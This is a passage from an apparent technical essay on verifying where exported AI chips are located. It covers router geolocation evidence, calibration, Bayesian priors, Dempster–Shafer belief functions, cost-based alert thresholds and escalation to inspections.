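This is a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state (a city) depends on the previous one and produces the observed evidence. Exchange-point records get a weight of 0.6, router names 0.4 and operators' files 0.3. The commercial database gets zero, so it can put a city on the list but adds no support for it. When the evidence for a router is missing or contradictory, PCS relies more on the neighbouring routers.

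To test the results, the researchers needed routers with known locations. They treated a router's location as known only if a measurement device got a reply from it within 2 milliseconds, which puts the router within about 200 kilometres of the device. This condition held for every intermediate router on 6,555 of 413,354 paths. The table shows the share of these paths on which the average error was under 200 kilometres.

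| Database | Its own locations | After PCS |
|---|---|---|
| DB-IP | 49.2% | 91.2% |
| IP2Location | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| MaxMind | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| IPinfo | 97.5% | 93.0% |

PCS greatly improved the three weaker databases, which is good evidence that conflicting hints are worth combining. But it made the best database worse, because when the delays along a path were unusual, it moved routers from correct locations to places that fitted the delays better. Adding evidence can reduce accuracy if the model gives too much weight to a poor source or too little to a good one.

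The paper's headline figure is that 94.2% of 4,747 paths had an average error under 200 kilometres. For all of these paths, the candidates from public sources included the right cities, so the figure measures how well PCS chooses when the right answer is on the list. The researchers tuned the settings on part of the verified set and appear to have included that part in the results, which may make the accuracy look slightly better than it is.

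Two cases show how delay can help or mislead even when nobody is interfering. On a path from Zurich to Indonesia, two databases placed a pair of routers in Amsterdam. The round-trip time of about 145 milliseconds was far too long for Amsterdam but consistent with Singapore, and PCS correctly reassigned them to Singapore. On a path from Miami to Sydney, one router was in Miami but had a round-trip time of 231 milliseconds, probably because the network hid the machines in between. PCS wrongly placed that router in Sydney, although the poor consistency score did show that the path was doubtful.

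### How far to trust a confidence score

The consistency score measures how well the hints and delays fit together, with values closer to zero being better. It is a poor guide to database quality, since the median was between −1.08 and −1.13 for all four databases. The researchers therefore added a second measure, alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how well the delays fit the path PCS chose with how well they fit a reference path, usually the database's own. In tests on the verified paths, the typical error was 3 to 6 kilometres where alignment was at least 0.8, and about 200 to 580 kilometres where it was below 0.2. Across the full set of traceroutes, alignment was below 0.2 for more than half of the DB-IP and IP2Location paths, compared with 15% for IPinfo.

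Alignment is a useful warning, but two paths can agree and both be wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Neither measure gives the probability that a location is right. Someone deciding whether to act on a chip's location needs to know that probability and whether it is calibrated.

A verifier is calibrated if about 90% of the claims to which it gives a 90% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. It can test this by grouping past claims by the probability they received and finding out how many in each group were true. If a verifier gave 90% to 200 claims about different sites and inspected them all, it should find about 180 to be true, though anything from about 172 to 188 could easily be due to chance. If only 150 were true, the claims it rated at 90% were true only 75% of the time, and it should correct later probabilities accordingly.

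*Overconfident Coordinates* describes its score as a calibrated signal when alignment is high, but it does not report a test of this kind. Eriksson and colleagues came a little closer when they sorted routers into fifths by the posterior probability of the chosen county. The fifth with the highest probabilities had much smaller errors than the others. This shows that the probabilities rank the cases sensibly, but not that they are calibrated, because a method that gave 99% whenever it should have given 80%, and 90% whenever it should have given 60%, would pass the same test.

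A good method has to be calibrated, but it also has to separate the chips that have moved from those that have not. If 95% of chips are where they should be, a verifier who gives every chip a 95% probability of being in the right place is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any individual chip.

For AI chips, the main difficulty is finding out the truth often enough to check calibration. A calibrated verifier would expect about two of every 200 claims with a posterior of 98.9% to be false, and it would need many more than 200 inspections to tell that rate from 2% or 3%. It would also have to choose some sites at random, because inspecting only suspicious ones would not show how often reassuring results were wrong. Inspecting 200 chips in one building would be a poor substitute for inspecting 200 sites, because owners tend to move chips in batches. A method calibrated on last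 year's smugglers may also fail on this year's, who have had time to adapt.

### Are the priors fair?

People object to the prior more than to any other part of the calculation. A verifier might give a chip a 3% chance of being in the restricted country if its owner is a large cloud company, and 30% if the owner is a new reseller in a country with many smuggling cases. Two owners with identical evidence would then get different results.

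| Priors (*A*, *C*, *O*) | Posterior from timing and address (*A*, *C*, *O*) | Posterior with the missing video (*A*, *C*, *O*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 98.9%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 92.1%, 7.0%, 1.0% |
| 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | 87.5%, 12.1%, 0.4% | 46.6%, 51.6%, 1.8% |
| Equal | 73.4%, 22.0%, 4.6% | 25.6%, 61.5%, 12.8% |

With all three signals, the cloud company's chip is very probably at its site, while the reseller's is slightly more likely to be in the restricted country. An honest reseller could fairly complain that the difference comes from other people's conduct. The priors can also reinforce themselves. If inspectors mostly visit countries with high priors, they will find most of their violations there, and the count will seem to confirm the priors even if diversion is just as common elsewhere.

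Equal priors are not neutral, because they assume that two-thirds of chips have left their permitted sites. They also depend on how the verifier draws up the list of hypotheses. Splitting *O* into two places with the same likelihoods would reduce the posterior for *A* from 73.4% to 70.2%, even though the chip and the evidence had not changed. Belief functions are another way to avoid these problems, since they let a verifier leave support uncommitted instead of dividing it among the hypotheses in advance.

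If a prior is stated explicitly, a chip owner can challenge it in a way that they can't challenge an official's hunch. Avellar and Grunewald already propose concentrating some checks on countries with a high risk of diversion, which implies different priors for different countries, even though nobody has written them down. John similarly requires evidence functions to be identifiable so that other people can reproduce their results.

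The verifier can also report the evidence separately from the prior. In the shared example, timing and the address record together favour *A* over *C* by 3.3 to 1. When the verifier also counts the missing video, the three signals together favour *C* by 2.4 to 1. The 92.1% for *A* therefore depends on the prior, which was strong enough to outweigh the combined evidence for *C*. Anyone who saw only the final figure would probably assume that the evidence favoured *A*.

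Varying the prior shows how much the result depends on it. If *A* comes out above 90% for every prior a reasonable person might choose, the argument about fairness matters little for that chip. Here the prior clearly matters, and the verifier would do better to get the video or visit the site than to argue over whether 3% or 30% is right.

Auditors could then compare the priors with the results of random inspections. If a country's chips had a 30% prior for diversion and inspectors found 2% of them missing, the prior should come down. The inspections would also have to cover countries with low priors, or the auditors could not detect a prior that was too low.

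A prior is easier to defend when it is based on what the owner did than on its country's reputation, because an honest company can explain its actions but can't do anything about that reputation. Avellar and Grunewald describe red flags in conduct that BIS expects exporters to notice, such as an order that doesn't match the buyer's stated needs or equipment that would not suit the declared location. A verifier who lowers the prior for *A* because of a red flag must not also count that flag as a signal.

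Audits can show whether a country-based prior is accurate, but even an accurate prior can put honest chip owners in that country under more suspicion than their competitors elsewhere. Whether to accept this is a political choice, and governments on opposite sides of an export control are unlikely to agree.

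## Combining the evidence with belief functions

Belief functions, which let a verifier leave support uncommitted, go back to the statistician Arthur Dempster. His 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* defined lower and upper probabilities for evidence that points to a set of possibilities instead of a single one, and gave a rule for combining sources. Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* turned this into a general way of weighing evidence, now known as Dempster–Shafer theory.

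### No evidence and evenly balanced evidence

Suppose two verifiers each have to say whether a chip is at the permitted site or in the restricted country. One has no evidence, and the other has two equally good inspection reports that place the chip in different locations. If they have to give probabilities, both will probably say 50%, although only the second has a serious contradiction to investigate.

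With belief functions, a verifier with no evidence gives zero belief to both places, while one with evenly balanced evidence gives each a belief of 0.5. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, lists this treatment of ignorance among the features that attracted readers to his book.

Equal priors change with the list of hypotheses, and a similar problem arises with distances. *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) illustrates this with a mixture of wine and water, but it also applies to a timing disc. Suppose a verifier knows only that a chip is within 400 kilometres of a landmark. Treating every distance up to 400 kilometres as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the chip is within 200 kilometres, while treating every square kilometre of the disc as equally likely gives 25%. The reply time supports neither figure. A belief function can assign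 all the support to the disc as a whole, without dividing it among the places inside.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Let Ω be the set of all the hypotheses, which is {*A*, *C*, *O*} in the shared example. A mass function *m* divides one unit of support among the subsets of Ω, with nothing on the empty set:

*m*(∅) = 0 and Σ *m*(*S*) = 1, summing over all subsets *S* of Ω.

Mass on {*A*} supports the permitted site. Mass on {*A*, *O*} supports the view that the chip is not in the restricted country, without favoring either of the other two possibilities. Mass on Ω is uncommitted.

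The belief in a hypothesis *H* is the total mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it:

Bel(*H*) = Σ *m*(*S*) over all *S* inside *H*,

Pl(*H*) = Σ *m*(*S*) over all *S* that overlap *H*.

The plausibility of *H* is at least as large as the belief in *H*, and the difference between them is the support that is compatible with *H* being either true or false. The plausibility of *H* also equals 1 minus the belief that *H* is false.

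Denœux explains where a mass might come from by describing a machine with two modes. In its normal mode the machine sends only true messages, and in its faulty mode nobody can predict what it will send. If it has an 80% chance of being in normal mode and sends the message "*A*", then {*A*} gets a mass of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to Ω and does not count against *A*, because a message from a faulty machine provides no information.

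In the shared example, the timing result gives 0.8 to {*A*} and 0.2 to Ω. The address record gives 0.6 to {*C*} and 0.4 to Ω. On the timing result alone, *A* has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, while *C* has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

### Dempster's rule on the shared example

If the two sources are independent, there are four combinations to consider, and the verifier multiplies the masses to get the probability of each.

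| | Address record reliable (0.6) | Address record uninformative (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing reliable (0.8) | Contradiction: 0.48 | {*A*}: 0.32 |
| Timing uninformative (0.2) | {*C*}: 0.12 | Ω: 0.08 |

The chip cannot be in both places, so the sources cannot both be reliable. The 0.48 in that cell is the conflict, κ. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other masses by what is left, 0.52, so that they add up to 1 again. In general, for any non-empty set *S*,

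*m*(*S*) = Σ *m*₁(*X*) *m*₂(*Y*) / (1 − κ), summing over all *X* and *Y* whose overlap is exactly *S*,

where κ is the sum of *m*₁(*X*) *m*₂(*Y*) over all *X* and *Y* that do not overlap.

This gives *A* a belief of 0.32/0.52, or 0.615. Another 0.154 remains on Ω, so the plausibility of *A* is 0.769. *C* has a belief of 0.231 and a plausibility of 0.385. *O* has a belief of zero, since neither source supports it, but a plausibility of 0.154, since both sources could be uninformative.

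Two methods used earlier are special cases of this rule. When each source puts all its mass on one set, Dempster's rule intersects the sets, as a verifier does with timing discs. When one source divides all its mass among single hypotheses, as a Bayesian prior does, the result is an ordinary probability distribution. Combining the cloud company's prior of 95%, 3% and 2% with the two signals gives 98.0% for *A*, 1.5% for *C* and 0.4% for *O*, and belief equals plausibility for each. Denœux proves that the order in which the verifier combines sources makes no difference, so a verifier can start without a prior and add one later if somebody can defend it.

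The belief in *A* depends on which set receives the mass. The calibrated timing region includes places near the site that belong to *O*, so the 0.8 should arguably go to {*A*, *O*} instead of {*A*}. The belief in *A* then falls from 0.615 to zero, because no evidence distinguishes the site from nearby places. The belief that the chip is outside the restricted country stays at 0.615. If an export control only bars chips from the restricted country, the verifier loses nothing it needs by making this change, and it no longer overstates what the timing result shows.

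### What to do with the conflict

After the division by 0.52, the results no longer show that almost half of the combined support was contradictory. Several other rules keep this contradiction visible.

Yager's rule moves the conflict to Ω, as *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* explains. This treats a contradiction as a loss of information. The Dubois–Prade rule, which Denœux sets out, moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, so the 0.48 goes to {*A*, *C*}. It assumes only that one of the sources is right when they conflict. The disjunctive rule makes this assumption in every case, so it takes the union in all four cells, not just the contradictory one.

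| Rule | *A*: belief, plausibility | *C*: belief, plausibility | *O*: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.615, 0.769 | 0.231, 0.385 | 0, 0.154 |
| Yager | 0.32, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.68 | 0, 0.56 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.32, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.68 | 0, 0.08 |
| Disjunctive | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.52 |

The disjunctive rule is too cautious to be useful here. Yager's rule and the Dubois–Prade rule give the same figures for *A* and *C*, but the plausibility of *O* is 0.56 under Yager's rule and 0.08 under the Dubois–Prade rule. Yager's figure seems safer, because both sources could easily be wrong about a chip in the building next door.

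Under both rules, the result can depend on the order in which the evidence is combined. Suppose a second, independent timing result also gives 0.8 to {*A*}. If the verifier combines the two timing results first and then adds the address record, either rule gives *A* a belief of 0.384. If it combines one timing result with the address record first and then adds the other timing result, the belief is 0.768. Dempster's rule gives 0.906 in any order. Denœux's remedy for the Dubois–Prade rule is to combine all the sources at once, but a verifier who receives evidence over several months would have to keep every original mass function and redo the whole calculation each time new evidence arrived.

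Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, suggest that how to treat conflicting evidence depends on which mistake is worse. A self-driving car should stop at the slightest evidence of a pedestrian, even if other evidence contradicts it. A car that only warns its driver might wait until the evidence agrees, because too many warnings are distracting. Their model lets the user set the standard the evidence must meet separately from the evidence itself. Similarly, evidence about a chip's location that is much too weak to justify a penalty may still justify a phone call.

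### Discounting a doubtful source

Instead of changing the rule, the verifier can weaken a source before combining it. If *r* is the source's reliability, from 0 to 1, discounting multiplies every mass by *r* and moves the remainder to Ω:

*m*′(*S*) = *r* *m*(*S*) for every *S* other than Ω,

*m*′(Ω) = 1 − *r* + *r* *m*(Ω).

Suppose the verifier learns that the address database often lists head offices, and halves the record's reliability. The mass on {*C*} falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the conflict falls from 0.48 to 0.24. Dempster's rule then gives *A* a belief of 0.737 and a plausibility of 0.921, and *C* a belief of 0.079 and a plausibility of 0.263.

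A verifier must not count the same doubt twice. Discounting a report that places the chip in *C* with certainty, using *r* = 0.6, produces the same mass function that the address record started with. If that 0.6 already allowed for head offices, the verifier should not halve it for the same reason. The verifier should also set the discounts before it sees how the sources combine. Otherwise it can reach almost any conclusion by discounting the source it dislikes.

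### The missing video

If the verifier treats the missing video as total ignorance, it puts all the mass on Ω. Combining this with any other mass function leaves the other unchanged, so the belief in *A* stays at 0.615. In the Bayesian calculation, the missing video lowered the probability of *A* from 98.9% to 92.1% because the verifier had assumed that owners of misplaced chips are eight times as likely as other owners to supply no video.

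Belief functions can use that assumption too, through a method in Shafer's 1976 book for turning likelihoods into masses. The verifier divides each likelihood by the largest one to get the plausibilities, which are 1 for *C* and *O* and 0.125 for *A*. The mass function with those plausibilities and nested sets has 0.875 on {*C*, *O*} and 0.125 on Ω. The 0.875 goes to {*C*, *O*} because a refusal suggests that the chip has left the site but not where it went.

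| Treatment of the missing video | *A*: belief, plausibility | *C*: belief, plausibility | *O*: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 0.615, 0.769 | 0.231, 0.385 | 0, 0.154 |
| Weak evidence (0.3 on {*C*, *O*}) | 0.528, 0.660 | 0.283, 0.472 | 0, 0.189 |
| Same likelihoods as the Bayesian calculation | 0.167, 0.208 | 0.500, 0.833 | 0, 0.333 |

How the verifier treats the missing video affects which location ranks first more than the choice between Dempster's rule and Yager's does. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, praises belief functions for handling missing data naturally. That praise is fair when a sensor has failed, but not when an owner may be withholding the signal. A Bayesian verifier can also ignore the video, by giving its absence the same likelihood at every location. The difference is that belief functions treat the missing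 video as uninformative by default, while a Bayesian verifier has to choose a likelihood for its absence.

### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. His example involved medical diagnoses, but the same problem arises when locating a chip. One source puts 0.99 on {*A*} and 0.01 on {*O*}, and another puts 0.99 on {*C*} and 0.01 on {*O*}. The sources overlap only on *O*, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales this up to 1. The verifier is then certain that the chip is in *O*, even though each source put only 0.01 on it.

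Changing the numbers doesn't prevent this result. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a milder example, with 0.9 and 0.1, in which the third hypothesis still receives all the support. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the inputs as even harder to accept than the result itself.

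The result is logical, though, because the first source gives *C* a plausibility of zero and the second gives *A* a plausibility of zero. If both are completely reliable, *O* is the only place left. Bayes' rule would give the same result with likelihoods in the same proportions. The example therefore mainly shows the danger, described earlier, of letting a hypothesis fall to zero. Moving just 0.001 of each source's mass from the hypothesis it favours to the one it excluded gives *A* and *C* 0.476 each and reduces *O* from 1 to 0.048.

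One reply from defenders of the rule is to discount the sources, and a tiny discount is enough. If the verifier allows a 1% chance that each source is worthless, *A* and *C* each have a belief of 0.490 and *O* has 0.015. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which argues for a rival rule, objects that discounting must not be an "artificial ad-hoc mechanism" for repairing a bad result. That is a good objection to choosing the discount after seeing a bad result. It has less force for a verifier of chip locations, who should never have treated an address record or an inspection as infallible.

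Another reply is to enlarge the list of hypotheses. Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who developed his own version of the theory, left the conflict on the empty set, where it can mean that the truth is not on the list. In Zadeh's example, that puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on *O*. For a chip, *O* already covers every other place on Earth, so adding another location cannot help, but the list may omit something else. The chip may have been at the site in the morning and across the border by night, or the two sources may have observed different chips with the same label. A list that recorded time and identity as well as place would remove the contradiction. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, another paper in favour of the rival approach, objects that this abandons the model the verifier wanted to use, but if the chip did move, that model was wrong. *DSmT* similarly objects that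 a defence by the researcher Rolf Haenni solves a modified version of the example and leaves the original open.

It is also common to treat high conflict as a sign that something is wrong, and to withhold the combined result until someone finds the cause. This would catch Zadeh's example, where κ is 0.9999, but it is unreliable as a general alarm. Two sources that each divide their support equally among *A*, *C* and *O* agree completely, yet their conflict is 0.67. Conflict also tends to grow as evidence accumulates. Adding the second timing result to the shared example raised κ from 0.48 to 0.576, even though it agreed with the first. A verifier could instead look at which pairs of sources conflict, and compare the level of conflict with what is normal for chips at sites it has inspected.

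### When the masses are not probabilities

A different objection concerns what the results mean. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, give an example with three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. One source puts 1/4 on {*a*} and 3/4 on {*b*, *c*}. The other puts 1/2 on {*a*, *b*} and 1/2 on {*c*}. If these are probabilities from a single distribution, *a* must have 1/4, *c* must have 1/2, and *b* gets the remaining 1/4. Dempster's rule instead gives 1/7 to *a*, 3/7 to *b* and 3/7 to *c*.

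An audit of a fleet shows why they differ. Suppose one survey finds a quarter of the chips at site *a*, and another finds half of them at site *c*. Dempster's rule multiplies 1/4 by 1/2 and assigns an eighth of the chips to both sites at once. Because this is impossible, the rule discards that eighth and scales up the rest. But no chip was ever at both sites, and both surveys described the same fleet correctly, so there was no conflict to remove.

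Brodzik and Enders prove that for two sources of this form, the rule agrees with probability only when κ is zero. In one of their examples, the first source leaves a quarter of its mass uncommitted. Dempster's rule then puts *b* between 2/7 and 3/7, while ordinary probability puts it between 0 and 1/4, so the ranges don't overlap. *On the mathematical theory of evidence and Dempster's rule of combination* finds the same inconsistency and reports that combining the sources differently can remove it.

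Defenders answer that the masses were never meant to partially describe one unknown distribution. Shafer recalls that reviewers of his 1976 book often wanted to read beliefs as lower bounds on probabilities, which he says belong to a good but different theory. In his account, the probabilities are about what each piece of evidence means, as with the two-mode machine. Denœux also denies that belief functions are a theory of imprecise probabilities.

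The answer is consistent, but it means that a verifier should not put fleet statistics into Dempster's rule. It also makes the output harder to use. Most people who see "belief 0.615, plausibility 0.769" will assume that the true probability lies between them, and the theory's literature encourages that reading. Dempster called the two numbers lower and upper probabilities, and Cuzzolin describes belief functions as bounds on probability values. A verifier who reports the figures should explain that belief measures how much of the evidence supports a location, and plausibility measures how much does not contradict it.

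### How the two methods compare

The two methods give very different results for the shared example, mostly because their inputs differ. The Bayesian calculation treated the timing result as 40 times as likely at *A* as in *C*, and the address record as 12 times as likely in *C* as at *A*. A mass of 0.8 on {*A*} corresponds to a ratio of only 5, and 0.6 on {*C*} to a ratio of 2.5. To match the Bayesian ratios, the masses would have to be 0.975 and 0.917. Dempster's rule would then give *A* a belief of 0.765 and a plausibility of 0.784, while Bayes' rule with equal priors gave *A* 73.4%. When both methods use evidence of the same strength, the choice between them hardly matters here. The conflict, κ, is still 0.89, so a verifier who looked only at that value would have discarded the result.

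Belief functions need no prior, which is their main advantage when governments cannot agree on how suspicious to be of a particular country. Dividing *O* into several places also leaves the belief and plausibility of *A* unchanged, whereas it lowered the Bayesian probability with equal priors. But the verifier still has to justify the masses. It can test a Bayesian likelihood by measuring, for example, how often chips at known sites produce a certain result. It is harder to say what observation would show that a mass should have been 0.7 instead of 0.8. If the verifier estimates masses from likelihoods, as with the video, it needs the same data as Bayes' rule, apart from the prior.

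Dependence between sources is a problem for both methods. Dempster's rule requires what Shafer called "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". If a verifier mistakenly counts a copy of the address record as a separate source, the belief in *C* rises from 0.231 to 0.512 and the belief in *A* falls from 0.615 to 0.390, which puts *C* ahead of *A*. Critics complained that Shafer offered only intuition as a test of independence, while probability theory has a definition. Shafer replied that Bayesians make the same intuitive judgement when they decide whether the definition applies. That is true, but a Bayesian who knows how two sources depend on each other has a standard way to express that dependence. Denœux notes that people can rarely specify the dependence between belief functions. Under the cautious rules mentioned earlier, combining a source with its own copy leaves the beliefs unchanged.

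Bayes' rule needs one number for each hypothesis, while a mass function may need one for every non-empty set of hypotheses. Three hypotheses have 7 such sets, and 20 have more than a million. Denœux thinks this is rarely a problem in practice, because most sources put mass on only a few sets. There is also a shortcut for single hypotheses, because the plausibility of each is proportional to the product of its plausibilities under the separate sources. For *A*, *C* and *O*, the products are 1 × 0.4, 0.2 × 1 and 0.2 × 0.4, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the plausibilities found earlier. More flexible models can be much slower. Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that the computation in their model belongs to a class of counting problems thought to have no efficient general solution.

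Bayesian results are easier to explain to an official who wants a single number, and a verifier can check them against later inspections. Belief functions also show how much of the support is uncommitted, which a single number doesn't, but that advantage largely disappears if the verifier uses Dempster's rule and doesn't report κ. For chips whose timing and address errors someone has measured, Bayes' rule seems the better main method, with belief functions as a check on how much of the conclusion came from the prior. When the evidence is mostly documents and nobody can defend a prior, belief functions could reasonably be the main method, with Bayes' rule as the check. Shafer would probably accept choosing between them this way, since he has always regarded both methods as tools that may or may not suit a particular problem.

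### Where people have used belief functions

No published system for verifying the location of AI chips appears to use belief functions. John's framework for location proofs would allow them, since it doesn't prescribe a method for combining evidence.

The closest use in AI verification concerns the origin of content, not the location of hardware. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) combines cryptographic records, watermarks and other evidence that a piece of media came from an AI system. Each source *i* has a score *s*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ that depends on the legal setting, and the combined support is

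1 − (1 − *w*₁*s*₁)(1 − *w*₂*s*₂)(1 − *w*₃*s*₃).

This is Dempster's rule for sources that all support the same conclusion. Two sources with masses of 0.8 and 0.6 on {*A*} would give a combined mass of 0.92. The formula cannot include a source that supports the opposite conclusion, so it could not handle the shared example.

Intelligence analysis is a closer comparison. Shafer reports that US federal intelligence agencies widely used a system built by John Lowrance. Analysts rated the strength of each argument on a simple scale, and the software combined the ratings using discounting and Dempster's rule. Its wide use shows that analysts found the method usable, but Shafer gives no figures on whether it made their conclusions more accurate.

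*DBF* (Lee and Kwon, 2022) combines several programs that detect objects in photographs. For each detection, it sets the mass on "target" equal to the program's precision, meaning the share of its detections at that score or above that were correct on a separate set of images. It divides the rest between "not a target" and "uncertain" by comparing the program with an estimate of the best achievable performance. The paper reports that, on three collections of images, the combination detected objects more accurately than any single program and than Bayesian or weighted-sum combinations. This way of setting the masses could carry over to chips if a verifier had inspected enough sites to measure how often each signal was right.

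Cuzzolin used belief functions to estimate the position of a person's body from images, which is a positioning problem on a small scale. The method did better than Cuzzolin's own versions of two standard statistical techniques. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) combined sound, text, video and bodily signals to classify people's emotions. When they added severe noise to the sound, their system was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for systems that combined the signals by learned weights. They also used conflict between the signals to flag cases for a person to review. Checking the 20% of cases flagged would have caught 80% of the system's errors.

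That last result is the best evidence that conflict can be a useful alarm, despite its faults, when a system has learned from examples how much conflict is normal. Such an alarm would suit a verifier with 100,000 chips and few inspectors. But Usama and Jung had large sets of labelled examples, and their noise was random. Chip verifiers have few confirmed cases of diversion to learn from, and an owner who is hiding a chip will try to make the signals agree.

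## Deciding what a result justifies

However the verifier combines the evidence, it still has to decide what to do about each chip. When it checks 100,000 chips, even a good test will flag thousands that are where they should be.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a fleet. A test correctly flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is about the rate at which BFT-PoLoc wrongly rejected honest hosts. That makes 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false alarms, so only 15% of the 5,850 alerts are correct.

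An alert is 18 times as likely for a diverted chip as for one in its proper place, which is fairly strong evidence. But the odds of diversion before the alert were 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 raises them to about 1 to 5.5. If 10% of the chips were diverted, 67% of the same test's alerts would be correct. If 0.1% were diverted, less than 2% would be. Since the true share is unknown, nobody can say in advance how far to trust an alert.

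The obvious remedy is to test the flagged chips again. How much this helps depends on what caused the false alarms.

| Rule for flagging a chip | Chips flagged | Diverted chips among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |
| Two alerts, errors independent | About 1,058 | 810 | 77% |
| Two alerts, half the false alarms from lasting faults | About 3,350 | 810 | 24% |
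| Two alerts, all errors from lasting causes | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |

If the errors are independent, only 5% of the false alarms recur and the share of flags that are correct rises to 77%, but the verifier misses 190 diverted chips instead of 100. If an odd network route caused the first false alarm, however, it will also cause the second, and repeating the test won't help. The third row shows how much of the benefit disappears if 2,475 honest chips have routes that trigger an alert every time and the other false alarms occur at random.

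In practice, false alarms will probably come in clusters, because all the chips in a building share its network connection. The 4,950 false alarms might come from five large data centres with unusual routes. Clustering makes repeating the test less useful, but it also means that a single visit could clear about a thousand chips.

### Setting thresholds from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a chip is diverted, *M* the cost of missing a diversion and *F* the cost of a false accusation. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and making an accusation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. An accusation is the cheaper of the two when

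*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If a false accusation is four times as costly as a missed diversion, the threshold is 80%.

The verifier usually has a third choice, which is to gather more evidence. If a further check costs *K* and settles the matter, it is the cheapest choice whenever

*K*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *K*/*F*.

Suppose the losses are 1 unit for the check, 20 for a missed diversion and 80 for a false accusation. The verifier should then leave a chip alone if *p* is below 5%, accuse the owner if it is above 98.75%, and check further in between. The middle range is wide because the loss from a check is small compared with the loss from a mistake. An alert that is right 15% of the time and a double alert that is right 77% of the time both fall in this range.

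An "undecided" result is, in practice, a reason to collect more evidence. In the shared example, timing and the address record left a 0.9% chance that the chip was in the restricted country, too low to justify a check at these costs. The missing video raised the chance to 7.0%, which is high enough to justify a visit but far too low to justify an accusation.

No real check settles everything, and the range in which a check is worth doing narrows as the check gets less reliable. If it shares its errors with the earlier evidence, it may not be worth doing even if it costs nothing. It is also hard to agree on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed diversion harms the country that imposed the control, while a false accusation mainly harms the chip's owner, so an agency that sets the figures for both may set *F*, the figure for a false accusation, too low. The agency should at least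 publish both figures before it sees any results.

A verifier who uses belief functions has two numbers, belief and plausibility, to compare with the thresholds. One cautious rule is to investigate when the plausibility of diversion is above the lower threshold, and to accuse only when the belief in diversion is above the upper one. The cost formulas don't strictly apply, because neither number is a probability, but the rule prevents uncommitted support from counting towards an accusation.

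### From a repeated ping to a site visit

After an alert, the cheapest check should come first, and each later check should have different ways of failing from the one before it.

1. **Repeat the timing.** The verifier measures again on other days, and from landmarks with other operators and internet providers. This removes false alarms from congestion and from single faulty landmarks.
2. **Check the network path.** The verifier traces the route to the chip and finds out whether the data centre has changed provider. This can explain a lasting detour, which repeated timing cannot.
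3. **Ask for video.** An auditor directs a live walkthrough, which doesn't depend on the network's delays. The verifier records when the owner received the request and what the owner answered.
4. **Inspect.** An inspector visits and tests the identity of a sample of chips.

This is close to the layered scheme of Avellar and Grunewald, who would also inspect high-risk exports without waiting for an alert.

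A drawback of this order is that requesting video alerts the owner, which the first two steps need not do. Anyone with something to hide then has time to prepare for the inspector. If the probability of diversion is already high, the verifier should consider skipping the video and arriving unannounced.

### A three-level gate tested on phones

Ootani tested this kind of escalation with the phone-location scoring system described earlier. The system scores each reported location from 0 to 1. It lets the user proceed if the score is high, refuses if it is low, and otherwise requires a stronger check, called "step-up". The table compares this system with one that can only accept or refuse, using 4,000 genuine and 6,000 faked journeys, all simulated.

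| Score needed to proceed | Faked journeys accepted, either gate | Genuine journeys refused, two-level gate | Genuine journeys refused, three-level gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 11.4% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 1.43% | 0% |

Raising the pass mark from 0.80 to 0.95 cut the share of fakes accepted by almost three-quarters. With a gate that could only accept or refuse, this also meant refusing 57 genuine users. The three-level gate sent those users to the stronger check instead.

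The last column contains zeros because the simulation assumed that genuine users would always pass the stronger check and fakers would always fail it. Ootani did not build that check. For chips, the equivalent would be assuming a perfect inspector. The study does show that a third response lets the verifier set a stricter pass mark without refusing borderline honest cases outright. At the same rate, the verifier would send about 1,400 honest chips from a fleet of 100,000 for further checks.

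Ootani also recorded a few journeys on a real phone. When the phone reported a location about 550 metres from its true one, the system accepted all 60 reports with a pass mark of 0.7 but sent all 60 to the stronger check with a pass mark of 0.9. In another test, the phone appeared to jump from Tokyo to Miami, which lowered the score to 0.22, and the system refused the report. It then blocked the next 31 reports, even though a phone that stays at a false location can score well.

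Chip verifiers could adopt this last feature, which Ootani calls a session latch. Once a chip has raised a serious alert, the case should stay open until somebody has done the stronger check, even if the chip then gives a run of normal replies. Ootani's system refuses any device that can't take the stronger check. That rule would not carry over well to chip verification, where a data centre that can't provide video should get an inspection instead.

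### Random sampling

Escalation starts with an alert, so it never reaches the diverted chips that don't raise one. Random sampling does. If a share *s* of a large fleet is missing and the verifier checks *n* chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

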